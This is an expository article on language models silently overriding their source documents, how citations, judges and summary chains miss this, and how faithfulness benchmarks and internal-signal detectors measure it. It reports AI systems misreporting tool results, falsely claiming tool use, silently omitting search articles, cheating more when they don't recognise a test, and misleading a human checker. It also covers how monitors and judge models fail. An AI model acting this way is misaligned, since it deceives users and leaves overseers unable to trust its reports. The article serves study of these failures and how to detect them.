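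The same reasoning explains why the model's reliance on the context rises and then falls during training. Early on, the model does badly on examples that it can answer only from the context, and training on these shifts its attention towards the context. Once it has learned them, much of the remaining improvement comes from examples whose context agrees with what the model already knows. Goyal and colleagues show that the model improves on these by drawing more on that knowledge, which shifts its attention away from the context.

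Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction-tuned models lose some ability to use supplied text when the prompt has the standard chat format they were trained on, with markers separating the user's words from the model's. They also found that few requests in three common training datasets depended on supplied text, and they suggest that models learn from this to give the user's words less weight. If the format triggers the loss, the model probably still has the ability but uses it less in a chat.

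Pandere and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, and their results support the view that tuning adjusts existing parts. Mostly the same heads, in the same late layers, mattered in both versions, but the balance between them had changed. The table gives the share of prompts in which each model followed a false statement.

| Model | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after tuning | Passage, before tuning | Passage, after tuning |
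|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false sentence, but had little effect when a few sentences of invented detail supported the claim. Pandere and colleagues reasonably describe the change as a narrow gain in robustness, since every statement in the test was false. The same tendency to reject bare statements would be harmful when the source is brief but correct, such as a database entry or the output of a tool.

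Models rely more on documents when their training examples make the documents useful. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained with supporting text attended to it more and relied less on memory. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with zero to eight relevant documents per question. Training with more documents improved answers when the test documents were correct, but made the models worse at answering without documents and easier to mislead with false ones.

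This fits Goyal and colleagues' result if the added documents mostly contained information the models lacked. A model learns to use a document when it needs the document to answer. But a model trained to depend on its documents will also repeat their mistakes.

### From small models to the strongest ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internal activity to measure or change it. Jeripity Venkata cites copying heads and feed-forward layers to explain conflicts in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but tested those models only through prompts. The explanation may be right, but the models' answers alone cannot confirm it.

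After tuning, Pandere and colleagues' small models followed a single false sentence in 22% to 37% of cases, while the larger GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always followed one. The two groups answered different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the heads that explain why a small model rejects a false sentence may explain little about why a large model accepts it.

Most of the experiments on heads also reduce the conflict to a choice between two short answers. Pandere and colleagues kept only answers one token long so they could compare the two scores directly. A real report contains many tokens, and each one becomes part of the context for the next. If a model writes "30" early in its reasoning, its copying heads can later copy that number as easily as the one in the policy. This may be one reason models resist a document more after they have answered the question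 themselves.

The closest evidence from a much larger model is Anthropic's trace of how Claude Opus 4.6 produced the answer 491. An earlier calculation overrode the tool's result, so reducing the influence of the model's stored facts might not have prevented this.

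## Why users and monitors seldom notice

Anthropic knew that Claude Opus 4.6 had misreported a tool's result because the company had planted the wrong result itself. A customer of the refund chatbot doesn't know what the chatbot's documents say, and can't tell from the wording of a reply that it overrides them.

People are more likely to check an answer that surprises them, and an override usually makes an answer less surprising, because a model's memory holds mostly what is common. A customer who has shopped elsewhere will find 30 days unremarkable, and would be more likely to check the policy if the model had given the faithful answer, 14 days.

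### Citations added after the fact

Many chatbots cite a document for each statement, which ought to make overrides easy to catch. But a model can answer from memory and then attach a document that looks suitable. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. In their terms, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. (This is separate from an answer's faithfulness to its source.)

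Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from memory and cites the first document, the citation is correct even though the model didn't use the document to answer. If it instead cites the second document because it contains the word "Berlin", a reader who opens it will find no support for the answer.

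Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and cited a passage for each statement in its answer. The researchers then added a cited statement, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. The added words contained no real information, so a model that cites passages for their content should have ignored them.

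When researchers planted words in a randomly chosen passage, Command R+ cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had already cited for something else. The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That overstates the result, because the 57% was measured on passages with planted words, which ordinary documents don't contain.

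The 55% is even harder to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared each result with a run in which they planted nothing. Without the planted words, the model cited the already-cited passages 100% of the time, because they had been selected for being cited. With the planted words, the rate fell to between 79% and 90%. A high rate for these passages is therefore no evidence that the planted words attracted the citation.

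When Khan and Bhuyan planted words from Qwen's answer in another passage, Qwen cited that passage for the planted claim in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the rate without planting was zero, so the planted words explain the whole effect. In one case, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, Qwen gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still available.

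The model may have been following its instructions literally, since the words were in the cartoon passage by then. Even so, the citation was a poor guide to where the answer came from. Three search agents trained from the same model did no better. Their developers had rewarded them for correct answers, regardless of what they cited.

These experiments do not establish that the answers came from memory, because a model could find an answer in one passage and cite another. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested directly for answers from memory by replacing a date or other number with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory.

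In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, as did 93% to 98% of the answers from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore barely helped readers tell the two kinds of answer apart.

How often a model answers from memory instead of the document depends heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-7B did so 4.6% of the time when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century away. Abbas and colleagues also found that the first version of their experiment had roughly doubled the rates because they had altered the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Other studies that swap names or dates may have the same flaw.

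In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the passage's value and its own, and wrote that the source looked wrong. The other models almost never disclosed the conflict this way.

When a model answered from memory in this experiment, no passage it cited contained its answer. A reader who checked the cited passage for the number would have discovered the override.

### How often readers open the source

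Few readers seem to open the sources that a generated answer cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of people using Google, which shows a generated summary called an AI Overview for some searches. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on a search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

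The user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were still highly satisfied, and they often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even on chatbots whose references were less accurate.

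Users may check sources more often at work. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) surveyed users of a company's human-resources tool, and 48% reported clicking on its sources sometimes or often, while 52% reported doing so rarely or never.

These figures measure different things. Many Google searches need no checking, so 1% probably understates how often people check answers they care about. The workplace survey relies on people to report their own habits, and they may overstate how careful they are. Even readers who click through to a source will notice an override only if they find the relevant line and compare it with the answer.

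Citations can also make readers more trusting. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing sources beside a chatbot's answers made people more confident in their own answers. People who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the chatbot, though they still sometimes relied on it when they shouldn't have. When a model overrides a source but still cites it, readers therefore extend their trust in the source to the model's answer, and most never open the source. A company that waits for customers to report such errors will hear about few of them.

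### When the user cannot see the source

Some chatbots hide their search results and tool outputs, so the user can't check them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test of this kind on an early version of the model. An AI auditor played the user and invented the search results, and the model's instructions stated that the user would not see them.

The auditor asked the model what it would most like to look up, and the model searched for news about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The auditor returned fake articles reporting that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model replied that the field "has actually been progressing in some interesting ways" and described research from its training data as if it were recent news. It mentioned nothing from the articles.

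Anthropic then examined the model's internal features. A feature for *prompt injection*, which is text planted in a document or search result to manipulate a model, became active while the model read the articles. A feature for ignoring prompt injections became active before the reply began and stayed active as the model wrote. Anthropic also found active features that it labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations".

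Anthropic believes the omission came from training that teaches the model to ignore suspicious tool outputs. It found similar activity in several training sessions, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. Anthropic also had the model write analyses of the conversation about interpretability. In most of them the model judged the reply appropriate, but in 12 of 30 it mentioned that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

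A deliberate omission like this differs from an override caused by memory, in which the model replaces the source's version with a stronger competing answer. When Claude Opus 4.6 misreported the tool's result of 492 as 491, the features linked to deception became active only after it had written the wrong number. In the case of the omitted articles, the model seems to have classified them as manipulation before it replied, and then left them out. The evidence is suggestive but limited, since the feature labels are Anthropic's interpretations and the activity alone does not prove that these features caused the omission.

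The two failures probably need different remedies. Training a model to give more weight to its source might prevent an override, but it would not prevent this omission, because the model had already registered what was in the articles. The model would have to learn to tell the user that it was disregarding the articles. A monitor with access to internal activity might also catch such an omission before the reply begins.

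The articles were fake, and Anthropic notes that a model need not always mention an attempted manipulation. But real news can look just as suspicious. ChatGPT rejected real reports of Maduro's capture, though the blogger who supplied them could see that it had. If a model discards a real article from a hidden search without saying so, the user can't know the article existed.

### Judges that share the writer's memory

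A company could have a second model check the chatbot's answers. If the second model sees only the answers, it can assess only whether they are plausible, and overrides usually are. If it has learned that most refund windows last 30 days, it may even be more likely to flag a correct answer of 14 days than an override of 30.

Even if the judge is given the policy, it faces the same conflict between document and memory as the chatbot did. *Task Matters*, by Sun and colleagues, examines how the effect of such a conflict varies across tasks, including grading.

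The researchers first asked six models, in several wordings, whether particular answers to a question were correct. They kept the questions on which a model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. For each question, they prepared a passage that agreed with the model, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one is a dance party.

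They then used the passages in five tasks. All except copying were multiple-choice questions that let the model select more than one answer.

| Task | What the model should do | Effect of a contradictory passage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy the sentence that answers the question | Little effect |
| Passage only | Answer from the passage and ignore its own knowledge | All six models did worse. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 31 points with an implausible passage. |
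| Memory only | Ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge | GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89% to 34% with a plausible passage and to 72% with an implausible one. |
| Passage and memory | Give both the passage's answer and its own | Qwen2.5-7B selected exactly these two answers in 0.5% of cases with a plausible passage and 14% with an implausible one. |
| Two passages | Read one passage that agrees with it and one that does not, and give both answers | Qwen2.5-7B selected exactly these two answers in 1.3% of cases when the contradiction was plausible and 14% when it was implausible. |

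The last two tasks required models to disclose a disagreement, and the open models rarely did. GPT-5.2 probably struggled too. With two passages, it scored 60 to 67 out of 100 with partial credit, about what a model would score by always naming only one of the two answers.

The 31-point fall in the passage-only task seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models told to answer only from a document almost always did so, but the passages differ. Sun and colleagues deliberately made some of theirs hard to believe. They also counted every wrong choice as a failure, even when it did not match the model's memory.

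Some of the paper's results are unstable. In the main passage-only test, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 65% with agreeing passages to 29% with plausible contradictions. In a follow-up test of instruction wording, the same comparison under neutral wording showed a rise from 45% to 58%. The paper describes the pattern as unchanged, but it reversed for this model and task.

Models relied more on a contradictory passage when it included an explanation. The explanation raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70% to 86% in the passage-only task, where models had to follow the passage, and lowered it from 26% to 4% in the memory-only task, where they had to ignore it. Repeating the passage to reach the same length raised accuracy about as much in the first task and lowered it less in the second.

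Grading an answer against a reference resembles the passage-only task, since the judge should accept the reference whatever it remembers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 50 free-text answers this way, with instructions not to fact-check and to assume that the reference was correct. Two people graded the same answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

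$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.90 with each other, and GPT-4o's kappa with them averaged 0.79.

In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The passage recommended using sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this advice, and GPT-4o marked its answer incorrect, partly because the advice was harmful.

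This experiment is weak evidence by itself. Assuming graders would agree on 40% of answers by chance, the two kappas correspond to about 47 and 44 matching grades out of 50. GPT-4o may also have rejected the toothache answer out of caution about harm rather than a preference for its own knowledge.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. In it, 13 models judged whether an answer matched a reference, first with the correct reference and then with a wrong one swapped in. Each reference came with one matching answer and one that didn't match, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy of six judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the swapped reference was a random one of the same type.

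| Judge | Correct reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges did worst on answers that matched the swapped reference, often marking them incorrect. This is like penalizing the chatbot for accurately reporting an unusual policy. Some judges must also have approved overrides. Qwen2.5-72B scored 35.1%, so even if it rejected every answer that matched the reference, it must have approved at least 30% of the answers that contradicted it.

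The judges' accuracy probably fell because the references conflicted with what they had memorized. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a wrong reference that matched the judge's memory, the fall almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the grading instructions when there was no such conflict. Accuracy also fell less for facts that change quickly, which the judges may have memorized less strongly.

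GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on SciQ and at most 2.8 on the other question sets, which is evidence against Sun and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models may make the problem worse. But comparing two short answers is easy, and judges may do worse with longer documents. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5 checked legal citations, including some whose page numbers the researchers had changed. It accepted page 371 of a court decision as the source of a quotation about reading statements in context, but the quotation was on page 364, and page 371 discusses competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 may have remembered that the decision supports the point, or it may have accepted the citation because it named the right case.

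Models train on much of the same public text, so they tend to learn the same facts, which also limits how much a company gains from adding more judges. Suppose a chatbot overrides its source in 50 of 1,000 reports, and each judge misses 20% of the overrides. One judge would leave 10 undetected. A second judge would reduce that to about 2 if its misses were independent of the first's, but it would catch none of the 10 if both judges missed the same overrides because they had learned the same facts as the chatbot.

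The 20% may be too optimistic. A company might estimate it by planting random mistakes in reports, but these would be easier to catch than real overrides because they would not match anything the judge remembers. Lee and colleagues found the weakness in models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, so choosing a judge from another company might not remove it. They did not test whether a writer and its judge make the same substitution in the same document.

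### Chains of reports

Overseers often have more records than anyone could read, so they have models summarize them first. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize several hundred thousand records of the new model's behaviour during training, then rate every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour.

The review did find problems, including cases where the model falsely claimed to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called. But the ratings depended on the summaries, so if a summary left out something surprising or replaced it with something more normal, the second step could not recover it. Both steps also used the same model, which gave no protection against assumptions shared by the two steps.

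Losses compound when there are more stages. In an invented example, three models in a row summarize a company's logs, and each one drops 10% of the anomalies that reach it. Of 1,000 anomalies in the logs, 900 survive the first summary, 810 the second and 729 the third, so about 73% reach the overseer. If each stage loses a share *d*, the share that survives *n* stages is

$$(1-d)^n = (1-0.1)^3 = 0.729.$$

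Even a low loss rate adds up over successive summaries. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed to mention hidden code changes in 3.8% of summaries. At that rate, 89% of anomalies would remain after three stages of summarizing.

Testing each stage separately can hide the total loss. Each model in the example scores 90% because it preserves 90% of the anomalies in the text it receives. To discover that the final report contains only 73% of the original anomalies, the company would have to compare it with the original logs.

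The calculation assumes that every anomaly is equally likely to disappear at each stage. Models with the same memories would tend to remove the same anomalies, so most of the loss might happen at the first stage. Fewer anomalies would then disappear overall, but the losses would be concentrated in particular kinds of anomaly. If losses are random, an overseer who misses one instance of a recurring fault will probably see another. But if every model in the chain replaces a certain faulty value with the expected one, the overseer may never see that fault, however often it occurs.

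An earlier report can mislead a final judge even when the judge can inspect the original evidence, although that access should help. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked whether a database had moved correctly to a new system. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work earlier. That judge deferred to the note and marked the migration as failed. A false note that everything was in order could be more dangerous than this false alarm, because it might lead a judge to approve a fault that it had seen for itself.

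## How faithfulness to a source is measured

Customers rarely notice when a chatbot overrides its documents, so the company running it has to measure how often this happens. Most methods compare an answer with its source one claim at a time.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A person or a model splits the answer into claims short enough to check separately. A checker then looks for support for each claim in the source. The score is the share of claims that have it:

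$$F = \frac{\text{claims the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Suppose the chatbot's copy of the refund policy gives a window of 14 days, but the company has since moved to 30. A customer asks how refunds work, and the model's answer contains four claims.

| Claim in the answer | Supported by the copy? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have 30 days to ask for a refund. | No, the copy gives 14 days | Yes |
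| The goods must be unused. | Yes | Yes |
| The money goes back to the original card. | Yes | Yes |
| The refund arrives within a week. | Yes | Yes |

The answer scores 75% for faithfulness and 100% for factuality.

The 75% score doesn't show that the answer contradicts the policy. If the model had given the right refund window but replaced one of the other three claims with a claim that return postage is free, which the policy doesn't mention, it would also have scored 75%. A test for overrides therefore has to count contradictions separately from additions. The score also weights every claim equally, so the model could raise it to 90% by adding six correct details from the policy while still giving the wrong refund window. If it left the window out, it would score 100%.

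Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this kind of scoring in *FActScore*, which split model-written biographies into "atomic facts" and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims. But ChatGPT wrote the biographies without being given the articles, so the 58% measured its memory. This kind of score measures faithfulness only when the model was given the source.

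The standard for "support", called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement meets it if an ordinary reader of the source would agree to put "According to this source" before the statement. "According to the policy, customers have 30 days" fails, even if the company now allows 30. Raters first check that they can understand the statement, because they can't judge "It's 14 days" without knowing what "it" refers to.

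AIS leaves open whether the model used the source, because an answer from memory can also match it.

Human raters are slow, so most tests now use software. An *entailment checker* is a model trained to estimate whether one text implies another. Many of these checkers were built for short texts, and *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) adapted them to longer documents by comparing sentences. In its simplest version, every sentence *s* of a summary is paired with every sentence *d* of the document. The method keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results:

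$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \max_i\ P(d_i \text{ implies } s_j)$$

*M* is the number of sentences in the summary. Taking the best match can miss an override. For example, a policy sentence that allows exchanges within 30 days may resemble the false claim about refunds closely enough for the checker to accept the claim. The method can also reject a correct claim that draws on two source sentences.

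Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, publishes a checker that treats true but unsupported statements as errors. Its documentation gives the example of a text in which Berlin is the capital of France. If a model given this text answers Paris, Vectara counts the answer as a hallucination.

The alternative is a judge model, which receives the document, the answer and grading instructions. It can read a long document as a whole and explain its verdict. But it may also rely on its own memory, as the judges did when Lee and colleagues swapped their references. It could then approve the 30-day claim.

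### Telling reading from remembering

Even a perfect checker can't tell whether a model read a document that agrees with its memory. Let *r* be the share of answers that a model takes from the documents, and let *a* be the share of documents that agree with what it remembers. If the model makes no other mistakes, its faithfulness score is

$$S = r + (1 - r)\,a$$

Suppose 95% of the documents in a test agree with the model's memory. A model that ignores every document scores 95%, and one that reads half of them scores 97.5%. Solving for *r* gives

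$$r = \frac{S - a}{1 - a}$$

A score of 97% then means that the model read 40% of the documents, and a score of 98% means that it read 60%. A few mistakes by the judge could account for the difference between those scores. Testers rarely know *a*, so they usually can't do this calculation.

Counterfactual documents avoid the problem because *a* is zero, so the score equals *r*. Documents about invented people and places also bring *a* close to zero, since the model has nothing to remember about them. These invented documents can show that a model is able to read, but not whether it follows a document that conflicts with its memory. For example, a model could report every fictional refund policy correctly and still override a real company's unusual one.

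A company can apply the same idea to its own documents. It could ask the chatbot the same question with copies of the policy that give 14, 21, 30 and 45 days, and count how often the answer matches the copy. A chatbot that answers 30 each time would pass with the 30-day copy and fail with the other three. The company has to change the number everywhere it appears, including in titles.

A careless alteration can make a document implausible, and models resist implausible claims more, so a test may find more overrides than the company's real documents would produce. Tests can avoid this problem by using facts that changed after the model's training, because the document is then real and correct and only the model's memory is wrong. Walters and colleagues ran this kind of test with current Wikipedia pages. The test needs constant updating, since each new model has learned some of the changes.

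### The main benchmarks

Four widely used collections differ mainly in whether their documents ever contradict what a model learned in training. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is from Google, and Vectara runs a leaderboard for summaries. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of labelled answers that researchers use mostly to test detectors. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) is from Salesforce researchers.

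| Benchmark | Documents | Deliberate contradictions of memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Real documents of up to 32,000 tokens | None | Share of answers that the document fully supports |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Real articles to summarize | None | Share of summaries with unsupported content |
| RAGTruth | News articles, web passages and business records | None | Labels for individual phrases in each answer |
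| FaithEval | Passages altered or written for the test | About 1,000 of 4,900 questions | Share of questions answered according to the passage |

FACTS Grounding is a benchmark of 1,719 questions, each with a document and an instruction to answer only from it. Three language models from different companies judge the answers. They first reject answers that don't address the request, so that a model can't score well by writing almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports everything in the answer. When Google launched the leaderboard in December 2024, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%.

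When an answer passes only if all of its claims are supported, the pass rate is not comparable with the share of supported claims. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, about 67% of answers with 20 claims will pass (0.98²⁰). This standard suits readers who need the whole answer to be reliable, but it penalizes long answers.

In December 2025, Google included an updated version of the test in the FACTS Benchmark Suite, along with tests of memory, search and answering questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro led the suite with an average of 68.8%. The average is a poor guide to overrides because it also counts how well a model remembers facts, so a model could raise its average by remembering more even while overriding its documents more often.

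Vectara's original leaderboard used about 1,000 short documents, and the best models had unsupported content in under 1% of their summaries. In November 2025, the company switched to more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law and medicine. Gemini 3 Pro had unsupported content in 13.6% of its summaries of these articles. The rate is higher because the documents are harder, so it is not evidence that models became less faithful. The leaderboard relies on a single program to check summaries, and a summary made of copied sentences will score well.

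All three collections would count an override as an error if the checker noticed it, but they give models few occasions to commit one. A model that corrects every mistake it recognizes can get a perfect score on articles that contain no mistakes. Planting errors in the articles, as Li and colleagues did with Wikipedia texts, would make the collections test for silent correction.

RAGTruth is more useful than the leaderboards for studying what went wrong, because its annotators read nearly 18,000 answers from six models and marked phrases that contradicted the source separately from phrases that only added something. However, where a phrase is marked as a contradiction, the model may have either misread the source or overridden it. The six models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023, so their mistakes may differ from those of current models.

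FaithEval has three parts. The first removes the answer from a passage, so the model should reply that it doesn't know. The second supplies passages that contradict each other. The third pairs school science questions with passages that support a wrong answer. GPT-4o followed the passage on 47.5% of these questions, although it answered about 96% correctly with the original science.

GPT-4o's 47.5% on FaithEval is far below the 98% of cases in which GPT-5.5 followed a lone false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test. GPT-5.5 is newer, but the questions probably matter too, since a model can work out many science answers by reasoning. FaithEval also uses multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is usually visible among the options. Its results may therefore be weak evidence of how often a model changes a number while summarizing a report.

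### What developers test before release

Anthropic has tested whether its models invent material they were never given. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. The first set contains requests for work that requires a missing tool, such as running code or querying a database. The prompts in the second set refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. A model passes if it points out what is missing.

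Mythos Preview passed 84.8% of the prompts about missing tools and 93.8% of those about missing material. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 89.5% and 91.8%, respectively. With 500 prompts in a set, the two-point difference on missing material could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI ran a similar test for GPT-5 in 2025. It removed the images from questions about charts and checked whether models still answered. Its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

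Neither test can catch an override, because neither gives the model a source to override. A model may reliably report that a spreadsheet is missing and still change a number in a spreadsheet it does have.

OpenAI also reports how often its models give incorrect information. For GPT-5.2, the rate was as high as 5.8% with web browsing and 10.9% without it. These figures measure factuality, so if a web page contains an error and the model silently replaces it with the truth, the error rate goes down.

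A more relevant test appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In simulated sessions, one model played the user and another, the judge, scored the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. One was "input hallucination", which covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier messages from the user. If Mythos 5.1 had reported 491 after a tool returned 492, the judge would have had both numbers in the transcript.

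Mythos 5.1 showed significantly less input hallucination than earlier models. But this measure combines overrides with other failures, such as attributing words to a user who never wrote them, so overrides may not have fallen as much as the total. The judge scored every session, including those where the model had little to misreport. Anthropic warns that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models and are hard to interpret as absolute rates.

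The audit's judge, Claude Mythos 5, may have memorized the same facts as the model it was judging. Anthropic also lists limited coverage of very long sessions, including those with *compaction*, where a summary replaces earlier parts of the conversation. Compaction could matter a great deal for overrides because, if the summary changes a tool's result, a later report can match the summary exactly and still misstate what the tool returned.

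According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model up to that point. These scores cover the audit as a whole, so a model could improve them without getting better at reporting what its tools returned.

In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated classifier checked attempts made during *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, for final reports that contradicted the model's actions. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's attempts, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that reported 491.

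Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The comparison between models is more reliable than either figure, since both figures come from running the same classifier on the same tasks. The test would catch a model that claimed to have run a program it never ran. It might miss a report that changed one digit of the program's output, because the change is small and the output isn't one of the model's own actions.

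Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use found a few apparent overrides in which Fable 5.1 or a late test version replaced the web address of an internal resource with a slightly different one that had the wrong ending. A model might replace an unusual ending with a familiar one, though Anthropic gives no cause. In another case, the model needed the user's approval before deleting something, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. These cases were very rare, but the count includes only those that were detected.

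The table compares the tests by whether they would catch a silent override.

| Test | Would it catch a silent override? |
|---|---|
| Missing tools, attachments or images | No, because the model has no source |
| Questions answered from memory | No, for the same reason |
| Rate of incorrect information | Only if the override makes the answer false |
| Simulated sessions scored for input hallucination | Yes, if a session produces one and the judge compares the report with the source |
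| Final report compared with the model's actions | Sometimes, if the report clearly misstates the model's own work |
| Summaries of records with known hidden changes | Yes, if the model leaves out or replaces the change that the testers are looking for |

Rare overrides are hard to measure even with the right test. If a model overrides its source in 0.18% of the sessions where the source contains something unexpected, a tester would need about 1,660 such sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one override. If only one session in twenty contained anything unexpected, the tester would need about 33,000 sessions in total. Planting a surprising value in every session would greatly reduce that number. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that some behaviours are too rare to measure well with any feasible number of simulated sessions.

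Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this recognition shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages come from a judge's reading of the model's internal activity. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

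*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment in which a programming task tempted models to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and they concern cheating rather than faithfulness to a source. If honest reporting responds in the same way, tests that are recognizable as tests will understate how often models misreport their sources.

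Fable 5.2 also misled peralice, who was checking its work. An automated grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but the model's account of them seemed innocent, so peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader. The numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the code, enough to change what the code did. Peralice discovered this only by looking at the solutions more closely.

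### Detectors that read internal signals

Some detectors use a model's internal activity while it generates text. They don't need a separate model with knowledge of the subject, so they avoid one source of shared mistakes.

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses only attention. As the model writes each token, every attention head divides its attention between the supplied context and the words the model has already written. For each head, the method calculates

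$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

where each *A* is the average attention per token. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token gives 1,024 ratios. The method averages them over a passage of the answer and feeds them to a simple classifier, which learns from labelled examples which heads matter.

Chuang and colleagues measured the detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsupported passage a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector trained on question answering and tested on summaries scored about 0.85 when the researchers had already marked the passages to judge, but about 0.66 when it had to judge the text in fixed blocks of eight tokens. Using fixed blocks is closer to real use, since nobody marks the suspicious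 passages in advance.

*ReDeEP*, by Sun, Zang and colleagues, combines the two signals from their study of copying heads and late feed-forward layers. It adds up how much selected feed-forward layers change the model's predictions (*P*) and subtracts how closely the text that selected heads attend to matches the model's state (*E*):

$$H = \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}} P - \beta \sum_{\text{heads}} E$$

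The weights α and β come from labelled examples, and a high *H* suggests a hallucination. On RAGTruth, the method's AUROC was about 0.75 for Llama-2-7B and 0.82 for Llama-2-13B.
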